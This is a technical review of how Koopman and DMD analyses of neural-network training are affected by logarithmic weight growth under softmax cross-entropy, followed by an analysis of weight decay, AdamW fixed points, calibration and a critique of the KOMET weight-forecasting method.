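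They compared two sets of eigenvalues using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the eigenvalues in one set must move to coincide with those in the other. They then paired each eigenvalue with its closest match in the other set, swapped the members of randomly chosen pairs, and recomputed the distance, repeating this 100 times. The real sets count as distinct if few shuffled sets are as far apart as they are. For the two conjugate algorithms, 25% of the shuffled sets were at least as far apart as the real ones, so the test did not separate the algorithms. When either algorithm was compared with bisection, none of the shuffled sets were as far apart as the real ones.

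**Width.** In the next experiment, the researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for one epoch of SGD. For each of 25 random initialisations, they trained ten copies whose starting weights differed by about 0.1%. They recorded only the weights into the output layer, along with their values at several earlier steps (time delays), and kept the ten leading modes.

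The eigenvalues of networks with 5 and 40 hidden units did not overlap, while those of 10-unit networks lay closer to the 40-unit ones. Neither the 5-unit nor the 10-unit networks differed significantly from the 40-unit networks in the shuffle test, where 55% and 81% of shuffles, respectively, were at least as far apart as the real sets. Two 40-unit networks with different random initialisations were also about as far apart as 10-unit and 40-unit networks, so the method showed no clear effect of width between 10 and 40 units.

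To support the fixed-point condition, the researchers compared the final test losses of the ten copies, which were nearly equal. This suggests that the copies stayed close together, but it is weak evidence that they were approaching a fixed point. Copies of a classifier can have almost the same loss while all their weights keep growing, and the researchers list no weight decay among their training settings. A network with 5 hidden units probably cannot classify every training digit correctly, so its loss may have a minimum at finite weights, whereas the loss of a wide enough network does not. The theorem could then apply to one network in a comparison and not to the other.

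The researchers also trained two convolutional networks for image recognition, the small LeNet on MNIST and the larger ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They used Adam and computed eigenvalues in windows of 100 steps during the first epoch. In both networks, the first window differed most from the others, and the windows became similar after about 700 steps. Between steps 100 and 700, ResNet-20's eigenvalues changed more than LeNet's. In the first four windows, only 2%, 2%, 0% and 4% of shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one between the two networks' eigenvalues, so the test separated the architectures much more clearly than it separated networks of different widths.

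The researchers interpret the changes between windows as transitions in the training dynamics, and earlier work using other methods had found transitions at similar times. But a weight that grows without any transitions gives the same overall pattern. In the one-weight example under gradient descent, the fitted eigenvalue is about 0.980 in the middle of the first window, 0.993 in the second, 0.9985 in the seventh and 0.9987 in the eighth. The first window stands out and later ones look alike, although the update rule never changes. The real case is more complicated because it involves Adam and ten modes, so weight growth is only a possible contributor to the result. Still, similar eigenvalues in neighbouring windows are not evidence that training has reached a stable regime.

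### What 100 early steps can show

The experiment most relevant to weight growth used one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. Some trained normally and grokked. In the others, the researchers held the weight norm constant, which prevented grokking, so training and test accuracy rose at similar times. They trained each kind from 20 random seeds, with ten slightly perturbed copies per seed. They compressed the more than 65,000 output weights to ten main directions, added 32 time delays and analysed the first 100 steps.

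Runs with a constrained norm had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, while runs with an unconstrained norm had a complex pair outside it, which Redman and colleagues interpret as less stable training. The eigenvalues differed even though the test losses were nearly the same over these steps. To rule out different stages of fitting as the cause, the researchers also analysed the constrained runs over 200 steps, when their training loss had come closer to that of the unconstrained runs, and the difference in eigenvalues remained.

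Neither result meets the theorem's condition if the fitted eigenvalues are accurate. Oscillations fade in the basin of a stable fixed point, so the complex eigenvalues there lie strictly inside the unit circle. A pair on the circle describes an oscillation that never fades, and a pair outside it describes one that keeps growing. The constrained pair could lie just inside the circle, with an oscillation that fades too slowly to detect in 100 steps. The unconstrained pair describes a process moving away from any fixed point, at least during this window. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two kinds of run differ early on, but the theorem does not prove from this difference that they are not conjugate.

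An eigenvalue outside the unit circle does not establish that the weights will grow forever, either. Weights often grow quickly early in training and more slowly later. A mode with |μ| = 1.001 grows by about 10% in 100 steps, which is plausible for real weights. Over 10,000 steps it would grow by a factor of about 22,000, but the first 100 steps do not show whether that will happen. Distinguishing logarithmic growth from an approach to a distant finite minimum may take thousands of steps. Steady growth plus a little noise can also put a complex pair of eigenvalues outside the circle, as the small matrix above illustrates.

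Redman and colleagues had good reason to use the early window, since once a transformer has fitted its training data, its weights change little and a comparison would trivially show a difference. They suggest that the eigenvalues may make it possible to anticipate grokking. This experiment cannot test that idea, because constraining the norm both changes the training map and prevents grokking. Holding the norm fixed removes one direction in which the weights can move, so it could change the eigenvalues whether or not grokking follows. A better test would compare unconstrained runs that differ only in whether they eventually grok, to see whether the early eigenvalues predict which ones do.

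### Eigenvalues near 1 as a sign of convergence

In an earlier study, *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020) used eigenvalues to decide when to stop training. They trained a convolutional softmax classifier on MNIST for 1,000 epochs and applied DMD to its weights over the first 50, 100 and 500 epochs. With more epochs, important eigenvalues appeared and clustered around 1, which they took as a sign that training was nearing a fixed point.

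Logarithmic weight growth also produces eigenvalues near 1. If the weights grow like the logarithm of the epoch, a linear fit with an offset gives eigenvalues of roughly 0.98 at epoch 50, 0.99 at epoch 100 and 0.998 at epoch 500. In two of the three initialisation schemes tested, the test loss also rose during training. The study attributes this to memorisation, but growing logits would also raise the test loss. Eigenvalues near 1 are compatible with both explanations, and the data do not show which is right.

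Their pruning method is less exposed to this problem because it relies on the model's description of steps already taken, whereas a convergence test requires a conclusion about future steps. The method reconstructs the weights from the leading Koopman modes and sets the small weights to zero. With about 75% of the weights at zero, the network's training loss was comparable to that of the full network.

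### Replacing training steps with a linear model

Much of the early interest in Koopman models of training came from the hope of saving computation. In *Dynamical Systems and Neural Networks*, Dogra (2020) proposed Koopman training, which fits a linear rule to recorded weights and then uses it in place of the usual gradient calculation. He described training as a search for stable fixed points and expected the method to work best once the weights had entered the basin of such a point.

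A few months later, Tano, Portwood and Ragusa (2020), in *Accelerating training in artificial neural networks with dynamic mode decomposition*, alternated between ordinary training and DMD jumps. Their network had about 2.9 million parameters and predicted the concentration of an air pollutant. They fitted DMD to each layer's weights over 14 training steps, jumped 55 steps ahead, and then trained for another 14 steps. The final training and validation errors were about 100 times lower than without the jumps. For every number of fitted steps they tried, lengthening the jump reduced the error up to a point and then increased it.

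This network used mean squared error, which does not inherently drive weights to grow without limit, but even that does not make long linear forecasts safe. Normal training after each jump corrected the errors before they could build up.

Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, made longer forecasts without corrections. To keep the matrices small, they fitted a separate linear rule, without an offset, to the weights entering each hidden or output unit. They assumed the weights were close to a local minimum, which acts as a fixed point. Their main test was a small network that solves differential equations. They fitted the rules to steps 35,000 to 45,000 of a 60,000-step run and forecast the weights from there.

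| Network and optimiser | Runs in which the forecast lowered the loss | Speed relative to normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Equation solver, Adam | 84% | 98 times |
| Equation solver, Adagrad | 92% | 132 times |
| Equation solver, Adadelta | 100% | 141 times |
| MNIST classifier, Adadelta | 100% | 15 times |

The speeds apply only to the forecast steps. In the equation solver, these were at most the last 15,000 of 60,000 steps, so forecasting could shorten the whole run by at most a quarter. In the Adadelta runs, the typical error in a weight was about 0.4% of the distance it moved, but by then the weights were moving in largely straight lines, which are easy to extend.

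The MNIST forecast covered two epochs (1,876 steps) after five epochs of normal training. Logarithmic growth would hardly affect the accuracy of so short a forecast. In the one-weight example, a linear fit at the same point, extended equally far, is off by about 0.007 with an offset and 0.07 without one, for a weight of about 8.5. A linear model can therefore forecast well over two epochs and still do very poorly over two hundred.

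Dogra and Redman also tried rules for individual weights, on a simple network whose output units switch on when their input exceeds 1. Each weight then has one eigenvalue and no offset, so its forecast can only grow or shrink exponentially. The exaggerated growth helped in this task. Further growth did no harm once a weight was large enough for the unit to switch on, and performance peaked sooner than with normal training. With softmax and cross-entropy, however, exponential growth of the output weights makes the loss on every misclassified example grow exponentially, even when the top classes stay the same.

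Later work found that DMD can also fail to reconstruct the steps it was fitted to. *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training* (Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped and cropped images. DMD failed to reconstruct the training with 10 modes, and with 90 the reconstruction was unstable and oscillated. It also failed on ResNet-18 without these image changes. Weight growth need not be the cause of these failures. Changing the images at every epoch changes the training map, so no single linear rule applies throughout. Turjeman and colleagues also note that some systems approach a fixed point non-exponentially. For example, gradient descent on the loss θ⁴ approaches 0 like 1/√t. The update's eigenvalue at the minimum is exactly 1, and a sum of decaying exponentials eventually falls faster than the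 true weight.

Their alternative, correlation mode decomposition, assumes no particular shape. It groups weights whose paths rise and fall together and describes each weight in a group as

wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ w_ref(t) + bᵢ

where w_ref is a recorded reference weight. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two groups gave the highest test accuracy. The form suits logarithmic growth well. By the log t law, a single group could describe most of the late growth in a linear classifier's output weights on separable data.

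*Mode Dynamics* (2026) looks for directions of joint movement directly in the recorded updates and likewise fits no rule for how the weights evolve. Such methods can describe a completed run without treating growth as convergence. Forecasting the next 100,000 steps still requires an assumption about how the shared curve continues. For the output weights of a linear classifier on separable data, log t is a better assumption than an exponential.

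## Choosing weight decay for weights that set the softmax's confidence

A linear model can describe the long run of training only if the weights have a resting point, and weight decay can give them one. The weights that most need it are those that rescale the logits, above all the output layer. (For weights that a normalisation layer follows, decay sets an equilibrium norm instead of a fixed point.)

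### Why a penalty creates a minimum

With an L2 penalty, training a softmax classifier with K classes and no biases minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where L is the mean cross-entropy. At θ = 0 all logits are equal, so this objective equals log K. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the objective exceeds log K wherever (λ/2)‖θ‖² does. Any global minimum therefore lies within √(2 log K/λ) of zero, which is about 68 for ten classes and λ = 0.001. Since the objective is continuous, it attains its minimum on this closed ball, so a minimiser exists at finite weights even if the data are separable.

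For a linear classifier, the loss is convex and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to it. The argument that a minimiser exists also applies to deep networks, but they can have several minima.

### Weak decay and the maximum margin

On separable data, the minimiser's norm grows slowly as λ shrinks. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) shows that the minimiser equals log(1/λ) times a fixed vector in the maximum-margin direction, plus a remainder that grows no faster than log log(1/λ). Dividing λ by ten therefore adds about 2.3/γ to the norm, as does training for ten times as many steps without decay.

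To see why the direction tends to the maximum-margin one, take two classes and n examples. Let û be the maximum-margin direction, with margin γ, and let B be the norm of the minimiser.

1. B goes to infinity as λ goes to zero. The weights û log(1/λ)/γ have a data loss of at most λ and a penalty of λ(log(1/λ))²/(2γ²), and both vanish. The minimiser does at least as well, so its data loss vanishes too, which is impossible while the norm stays bounded.
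2. All weights of norm B pay the same penalty, so the minimiser has the lowest data loss among them. Its loss is at most that of Bû, which is at most log(1 + exp(−Bγ)), a bound that also appears in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020). This is less than exp(−Bγ).
3. If the minimiser has normalised margin γ′, its worst example alone adds at least exp(−Bγ′)/(2n) to the average loss, once it classifies every example correctly.
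4. Together these bounds give γ − γ′ ≤ log(2n)/B, which goes to zero.

Only one direction attains the maximum margin γ. If two different unit vectors did, their average would have a margin of at least γ and a length below 1, so rescaling it to length 1 would raise its margin above γ. With 1,000 examples and a norm of 50, the minimiser's margin is within 0.15 of γ.

Nacson and colleagues credit the result for linear models to Rosset and others (2004). Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extend it to homogeneous networks of any depth, showing that as λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser approaches the largest the architecture allows. Training is not guaranteed to find that minimiser, but they prove that noisy gradient descent does so for two-layer networks of infinite width.

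Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a linear classifier also approaches the maximum-margin direction without decay, but only logarithmically. Decay does not avoid this slow convergence, because getting closer to the maximum margin requires a smaller λ, which takes longer to act.

### The one-weight example with decay

With decay, the update of the single weight becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + η/(1 + exp(w))

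and its fixed point solves

λw = 1/(1 + exp(w))

Let p = 1/(1 + exp(w)) be the probability of the wrong class. The fixed point satisfies λw = p. As w increases from 0, λw rises from 0 and p falls from 1/2, so they are equal at exactly one value of w. Differentiating the update there gives the eigenvalue 1 − η(λ + p(1 − p)). For η = 1 and λ = 0.001, the fixed point is w ≈ 5.2, where p ≈ 0.0052. The eigenvalue is about 0.994, so a small deviation from the fixed point shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in about 160 steps.

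| λ (η = 1) | Fixed point w | Probability of correct class | Eigenvalue | Relaxation time | 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 96.6% | 0.958 | 24 steps | 100 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% | 0.994 | 160 steps | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 99.93% | 0.9992 | 1,200 steps | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 9.3 | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 9,700 steps | 100,000 |

Since p = λw at the fixed point, the eigenvalue is approximately 1 − ηλ(1 + w). The curvature of the loss thus makes the weight settle about 1 + w times faster than it would under decay alone.

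A linear fit with an offset predicts the correct limit near this fixed point, but not earlier in the run, while the weight is still growing logarithmically. With λ = 0.0001, that earlier phase lasts more than a thousand steps.

### Directions that the data do not constrain

Under plain gradient descent with decay, each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − ηλ along any direction in which the loss has no curvature. No deviation fades more slowly, because the loss of a linear classifier has no negative curvature. One such direction shifts all logits equally, and Kunin and colleagues showed that only decay moves the weights along it.

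After 1/(ηλ) steps, 37% of the initial deviation remains, and after 3/(ηλ) steps, 5% remains. A run shorter than 1/(ηλ) steps has not settled, even if its loss looks flat. If the learning rate changes during training, the fraction remaining is about exp(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With λ = 0.01, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a cosine schedule that falls to zero over 100,000 steps, S is 50, and 61% of the deviation remains at the end.

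Some free directions affect predictions on new inputs. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, built a linear model with 60 parameters, 20 input dimensions and 8 training examples. Of its 60 directions, 8 change the training predictions, 12 change predictions only on other inputs, and 40 change nothing. The training loss stopped falling within a few hundred steps. The weights along the 12 directions kept shrinking for thousands of steps, and the loss on new inputs fell as they shrank. The model uses squared loss, but a direction with zero gradient behaves the same way under cross-entropy.

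Momentum shortens the relaxation time with an L2 penalty but not with decoupled decay. In the common form of momentum, each step follows a running sum of past gradients, which multiplies a steady gradient by 1/(1 − β), where β is the momentum coefficient. An L2 penalty is part of the gradient, so it is multiplied too, while decoupled decay is applied separately. With η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, Kim measured relaxation times of about 480 steps for the penalty and 10,000 for decoupled decay.

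Decoupling the decay also moves the fixed point. Momentum amplifies the loss gradient but not the decoupled decay, so the two balance where ∇L = −(1 − β)λθ. With β = 0.9 and λ = 0.001, the weight in the one-weight example settles at 7.2 under decoupled decay and at 5.2 under an L2 penalty.

### The slow phase after the data are fitted

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) shows the two time scales in a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches about (0, 2) in roughly ten steps. These weights fit the example but do not add other numbers correctly. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. A smaller λ keeps the weights closer to the line and makes this movement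 slower.

Muşat proves a general version for networks with squared loss, in the limit of very small steps and very small λ. Once the network fits the training data, training approximately reduces the weight norm as fast as possible while keeping the training loss at zero.

The predicted time scale also appears in larger experiments with networks. Kim trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, with momentum and an L2 penalty. In the main run, training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps and test accuracy reached 90% after about 10,500. Across a grid of 27 settings, the time to reach 90% test accuracy scaled as a power of (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. The theory predicts 1.

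The late test loss fell about 25% more slowly than the theory predicts. Kim also measured the free directions at step 2,000 and tracked the weights' component along them. This component shrank several times more slowly than expected, which suggests that the free directions were rotating as the network learned new features. All these runs used one random seed.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23, each with its own combination of learning rate and decay. Among the runs that generalised, the time at which test accuracy began to rise was again proportional to 1/(ηλ). They instead attribute the slow phase to a small error that the L2 penalty leaves on the training data even after the network classifies all of them correctly. This error keeps changing the features.

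The timing does not distinguish between the two explanations. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models whose features never change also generalise late, on the same 1/(ηλ) time scale.

All three studies use squared loss, which can reach zero at finite weights. Under cross-entropy, the output weights also grow logarithmically after the network fits the training data, until weight decay balances the growth. The slow phase therefore combines growth in some directions with shrinkage in others.

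Image classifiers show a similar lag. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, turned decay on only after epoch 50, and the weight norm took many epochs to fall to the level of networks trained with decay from the start. Most layers in those networks feed into batch normalisation, so the data barely constrained the size of their weights.

### AdamW as a running average

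The one-weight fixed point also holds for full-batch Adam with an L2 penalty, which Hoover and colleagues used, because Adam stops only where the total gradient ∇L + λθ is zero. AdamW has a different fixed point.

Let u = m/(√v + ε) be Adam's normalised update. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrite the AdamW step as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−u/λ)

Each step replaces a fraction ηλ of the weight with the same fraction of −u/λ, so the weight is a running average of −u/λ over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. If every update pushes the weight up by the full amount, u stays at −1 and the weight approaches 1/λ. If three quarters of the updates push it up and one quarter push it down, all by the full amount, it approaches 1/(2λ).

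Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW without ε converges, and its learning rates never increase and have an infinite sum, every weight ends between −1/λ and 1/λ. Weights strictly inside these limits have zero gradient, while those at a limit have either zero gradient or a gradient that pushes them further out. Decay here limits the size of each weight, whereas an L2 penalty pulls on every weight in proportion to its size. On separable data the gradient of a linear classifier is never zero, so at least one weight ends at a limit.

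In practice, AdamW's ε can stop a weight from growing before it reaches the limit of 1/λ set by weight decay. In the one-weight example, the AdamW fixed point solves λw = g/(g + ε), where g = 1/(1 + exp(w)) is the size of the gradient.

| λ | Gradient descent, or Adam with an L2 penalty | AdamW, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 19.8 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 22.2 |

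The same λ therefore permits far larger weights under AdamW. PyTorch's default of 0.01 gives a margin of 19.8, above the 16.6 at which a float32 loss can round to zero. Barron and colleagues trained a transformer with a coefficient of 1, and its margin still reached about 18, because a logit adds up many weights and each can be as large as 1.

AdamW also settles more slowly. While the gradient is much larger than ε, the normalised update stays constant regardless of the curvature of the loss. A weight that starts at zero follows (1/λ)(1 − exp(−ηλt)), so even a direction that the data constrain can take 1/(ηλ) steps to settle. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

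The time 1/(ηλ) lengthens during the run as the learning rate η falls. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) trained language models using the Muon optimiser with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0048 to 0.00048, so 1/(ηλ) rose from about 2,100 steps to about 21,000. The weight norm peaked early and then fell steadily.

Apte objects that constant decay pulls training away from the minimum of the original loss, and proposes multiplying the decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak. With this schedule, his largest model reached the same validation loss in 30% fewer steps. On separable data, however, the original loss has no minimum. Decay that fades with the learning rate removes the point where the output weights would settle, so they could grow again if training continued long enough.

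Wang and Aitchison use the running average to choose λ. They trained image classifiers and a language model with 124 million parameters on data sets of different sizes. The best value of 1/(ηλ), measured in passes through the data, changed little with the size of the data set, while the best λ fell as the data set grew. With a fixed batch size, doubling the data would halve the best λ. They judged λ by performance, so even with the best λ, the weights may not have settled by the end of a run.

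The choice between decoupled decay and an L2 penalty may affect ease of tuning more than accuracy. Bjorck and colleagues found on language and reinforcement-learning tasks that decoupled decay was easier to tune but no better than a well-tuned L2 penalty. With the L2 penalty, its gradient λθ enters Adam's running averages and can outweigh the gradient of the loss.

### The cost in confidence and calibration

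Decay caps the model's confidence. In the one-weight example with gradient descent and λ = 0.001, the correct class never gets more than 99.5%. The cap is much lower for examples that are hard to separate. With an input of size γ, the margin m = γw satisfies

(λ/γ²)m = 1/(1 + exp(m))

so γ = 0.1 has the same effect as making λ a hundred times larger. The margin is then 1.6, and the model gives only 84% to a class that it always gets right.

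AdamW limits each weight to a magnitude of about 1/λ, and this limit can also be too tight. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) studies models that must learn sharply peaked probabilities. If the logits need an overall scale of β\*, spread over m weights, each weight must reach about β\*/√m. When 1/λ is smaller than that, the loss stops falling early. For β\* = 11.5 and m = 100, each weight must reach about 1.15, so a coefficient of λ = 1 is already too strong.

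Lowering confidence can improve or worsen calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are right. If one label in a thousand is wrong in the one-weight example, the calibrated probability is 99.9%. Decay gives 99.4% at λ = 0.001 and 99.8% at λ = 0.0001, so the model is underconfident. Without decay, a model trained on separable data becomes overconfident, as the image network of Soudry and colleagues did.

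Strong decay also changes the direction of the weights, and therefore the predictions. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, using a strong penalty and starting weights taken from the average images of the two digits. Its error was 4% on ordinary images and 59% on images altered to fool it, compared with 1.6% and 99% for an earlier baseline.

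They also tuned a small colour-image network that spread its probabilities over many classes when shown unrecognisable images. This is evidence that the network avoids overconfidence on strange inputs, but they did not test its calibration on ordinary ones.

The choice of λ need not depend on calibration. Dividing all logits by a single constant, chosen on held-out data after training, corrects the overall confidence without changing the top class for any input.

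### Too much decay in deep networks

In a linear classifier, the loss gradient at zero weights is usually nonzero, so training moves away from zero whatever the decay. In a homogeneous network of degree L, the loss gradient near zero shrinks like the weight norm to the power L − 1, while the decay term shrinks in proportion to the norm. For L ≥ 3, decay is therefore stronger than the gradient close enough to zero, and zero weights are a stable fixed point for every positive λ. For L = 2, both terms are proportional to the norm, and zero attracts nearby weights only if λ exceeds the fastest growth rate the data produce.

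Three layers with one equal weight w each show how this works. The margin is w³, and each weight follows

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηw²/(1 + exp(w³))

With λ = 0.1 and small steps, weights that start above 0.20 settle at 1.36, and those that start below 0.20 shrink to zero. When λ is above about 0.30, weights shrink to zero wherever they start. For small λ, the starting value below which weights shrink to zero is about 2λ, so ordinary settings rarely cause this unless the initial weights or the signal in the data are very small.

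AdamW is less prone to this collapse because its normalised step stays close to full size when the gradient is small but consistent. Decay can outweigh this step only where the gradient is near ε or mostly noise.

In the grid experiments of Pracher and colleagues, failures appeared in the same order as λ rose. Moderate decay allowed generalisation, stronger decay stopped the growth of the features that generalisation needs, and even stronger decay stopped the network from fitting the training data at all. Their theory follows one feature direction under squared loss and does not prove that zero is an attractor for the whole network, but it has the same competition between growth and shrinkage.

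The run length sets a lower bound on λ, and the acceptable loss of confidence sets an upper bound. Suppose gradient descent runs for T = 100,000 steps at η = 0.1. Reducing the free deviations to 5% requires λ ≥ 3/(ηT) = 0.0003. At that value, the weight in the one-weight example settles at 6.3, and the model assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.2%. If that is too much, a longer run allows a smaller λ.

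### Parameters that practitioners exempt

Training code often applies no decay to biases, normalisation gains or embeddings. Wang and Aitchison, for instance, exempted the normalisation layers in all their experiments. The proof that a minimiser exists holds only if the penalty grows with every parameter that can rescale the logits, so exempting one of these parameters can invalidate the proof.

Suppose the margin is the product ab of two weights and only a decays. Making b very large and setting a = m/b then gives any margin m with almost no weight decay penalty. The total loss can approach zero but never reach it, so it has no minimum. The table gives approximate values for gradient descent after a million steps from a = b = 1, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

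| Decay applied to | a | b | Margin ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Neither weight | 3.9 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Only a | 0.7 | 14 | 9.9 |

Exempting b from weight decay while decaying a makes b several times larger than it would be with no decay at all. Decay keeps shrinking a, which lowers the margin, and the resulting gradient pushes b up. b grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps, much faster than logarithmically.

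A transformer can have this structure if the gain in its final normalisation layer is exempt from decay and multiplies the signal entering a decayed output matrix. Applying decay to the gain, or fixing it at a constant, restores the minimum. If a model shares one matrix between the embeddings and the output layer, exempting the embeddings from decay also exempts the output weights.

Exempting output biases from weight decay is safer. If every class occurs in the training data and the other weights are bounded, raising one bias relative to the others eventually increases the loss on some example, so the differences between biases stay finite. The bias of a class that never occurs still falls like −log t. Gradient descent keeps the mean of the exempt biases at its starting value, so shifting them all equally has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. In a fitted linear model, that eigenvalue comes from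 the exemption, not from slow convergence.

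## A worked case of forecasting a classifier's weights

Classifiers used on changing data need regular retraining, which requires fresh labels each time. Hoover and colleagues built KOMET to avoid this by forecasting the weights that retraining would produce. Their explanation of why the softmax networks needed weight decay is partly wrong, and their measurements suggest a different one.

### One time step is a whole training run

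The networks have two inputs and four hidden units. Two-class networks have one sigmoid output and 17 parameters, and three-class networks have three logits and 27 parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on 1,600 labelled examples, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1.
2. Let the data drift a little, draw a new sample and train again from the previous weights. Adam's running averages carry over too, which cuts the number of epochs about ninefold. A penalty with coefficient 0.0001 discourages the weights from moving away from those of the previous cycle.
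3. Stop each cycle early, once the loss has gone 50 epochs without improving by more than 10⁻⁶, and record the weights.
4. After 300 cycles, compress the recorded weights to the few main directions that hold at least 99.5% of their variance. This takes 9 or 10 directions for the two-class networks and 5 to 7 for the others.
5. Use extended DMD to fit a linear rule to these directions, together with sines and cosines that follow the period of the data.
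6. Run the rule forward for 100 cycles without any new labels.

The time index therefore counts training cycles, not optimiser steps. Each cycle contains at least 50 epochs, and the recorded trajectory contains only the points where training stopped. An eigenvalue of 0.96 here means a deviation shrinks by 4% per cycle, which reveals little about the eigenvalues of a single training step.

Hoover and colleagues tested KOMET on six synthetic data sets with two input features. They compared the forecast weights with weights retrained on fresh labels in every test cycle and weights frozen after the first 300 cycles. The table gives the mean accuracy over the 100 test cycles and the lowest training accuracy in any of the 400 cycles.

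| Data set | Classes | How the data change | Lowest training accuracy | Forecast | Retrained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | The boundary flips every half period | 0.9900 | 0.9808 | 0.9982 | 0.5005 |
| B | 2 | The gap between classes widens and narrows | 0.9350 | 0.9915 | 0.9915 | 0.5218 |
| C | 2 | Both classes move along a closed curve | 0.9950 | 0.9948 | 0.9996 | 0.6138 |
| D | 3 | The classes orbit a centre | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9972 | 0.3326 |
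| E | 3 | Classes made of sub-clusters orbit at a varying radius | 0.9697 | 0.9965 | 0.9964 | 0.3379 |
| F | 3 | The classes move steadily outward | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.3314 |

The three-class runs in the table used a decay coefficient of 0.001, and the two-class runs used none. All results come from one random seed, and the test sets are small enough that a difference of 0.003 means little. The forecasts still clearly beat frozen weights and had at least 90% accuracy in every test cycle.

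Much of this success probably comes from the sines and cosines. On data set E, the largest eigenvalue of the fitted matrix has magnitude 0.8747, so any oscillation that the matrix produces alone shrinks by a factor of about 650,000 over 100 cycles. The data kept orbiting throughout, and a forecast that had stopped moving would have failed as the frozen weights did, so the sines and cosines must have kept the forecast moving. Reusing the weights from one full period earlier would be a harder comparison than frozen weights, and it needs no Koopman model.

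### What weight decay changed

A weight decay coefficient of 0.001 raised the three-class network's forecast accuracy from chance (about one in three) to 1.000 and cut the "linear-trend fraction" from 99.5% to 3.4%.

This fraction is best read as the share of the weights' variance over time that a straight line explains. For a single weight, one fits a line to its values against the cycle number and computes

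1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

The 3.4% cannot be a share of the 27 weights, because one weight is already 3.7%. If a weight follows a straight drift plus a cosine, a fraction of 99.5% means that it drifts over the whole recording by about 35 times the amplitude of its oscillation. At 3.4%, it drifts by less than half the amplitude. A sine wave with no drift can give 3.8% if the recording covers four periods, so 3.4% is compatible with no remaining growth.

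Rescaling the logits leaves the top class unchanged, so weight growth alone does not explain why accuracy fell to chance. The forecast must also have got the direction of the weights wrong. One possible cause is the compression step, which keeps only enough components to capture 99.5% of the variance. If a straight drift accounts for nearly all of the variance, the compression can discard the small oscillations that rotate the decision boundary. The forecast boundary would then stay still while the data orbit, just as with frozen weights.

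Data set F shows that a forecast can succeed despite a strong trend. Its network had weight decay, yet after Hoover and colleagues removed the trend, at most 0.2% of the total variation remained, so the trend was at least as dominant as in the network without decay. The standard fit failed because it had an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.944, which multiplies errors by about 10²⁹ over 100 cycles. Removing the trend before fitting and then adding it back gave an accuracy of 1.0000. Data set F is an easy test of extrapolation, because classes that move apart become easier to distinguish, but the same treatment might have worked for the three-class network without any decay, at least for 100 cycles.

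### A sigmoid is a two-class softmax

Softmax is exactly invariant only to adding a constant to every logit. Rescaling the logits changes the loss, so softmax does not have the exact scale invariance to which Hoover and colleagues attribute the drift. They also say that sigmoid networks need no weight decay because their gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

The sigmoid function turns one score s into the probability of the first class, and it can be rewritten as

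σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) = exp(s)/(exp(s) + exp(0))

The right-hand side is the softmax probability for logits s and 0. If both logits can vary, the first class has probability σ(z₁ − z₂). The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives this equivalence and gives the gradient for an input x as (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability and y is the 0 or 1 label. The multiclass gradient has a similar form, so it saturates too. When the correct logit leads every other by 10, the total probability of the wrong classes is 0.000045 for the sigmoid and 0.000091 for a three-class softmax.

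A saturating gradient slows weight growth but doesn't stop it. Soudry and colleagues proved their log t theorem first for the sigmoid's loss and then for softmax. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear sigmoid classifier with at least as many input dimensions as examples. With that many dimensions, the training data are separable even if the labels are noisy, so the weights grow without limit.

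The growth rates differ slightly. When plain gradient descent starts from zero on one example with input 1 and a separate weight for each logit, only one logit moves with a sigmoid. With softmax, the correct logit rises while the wrong ones fall, so the margin m grows faster.

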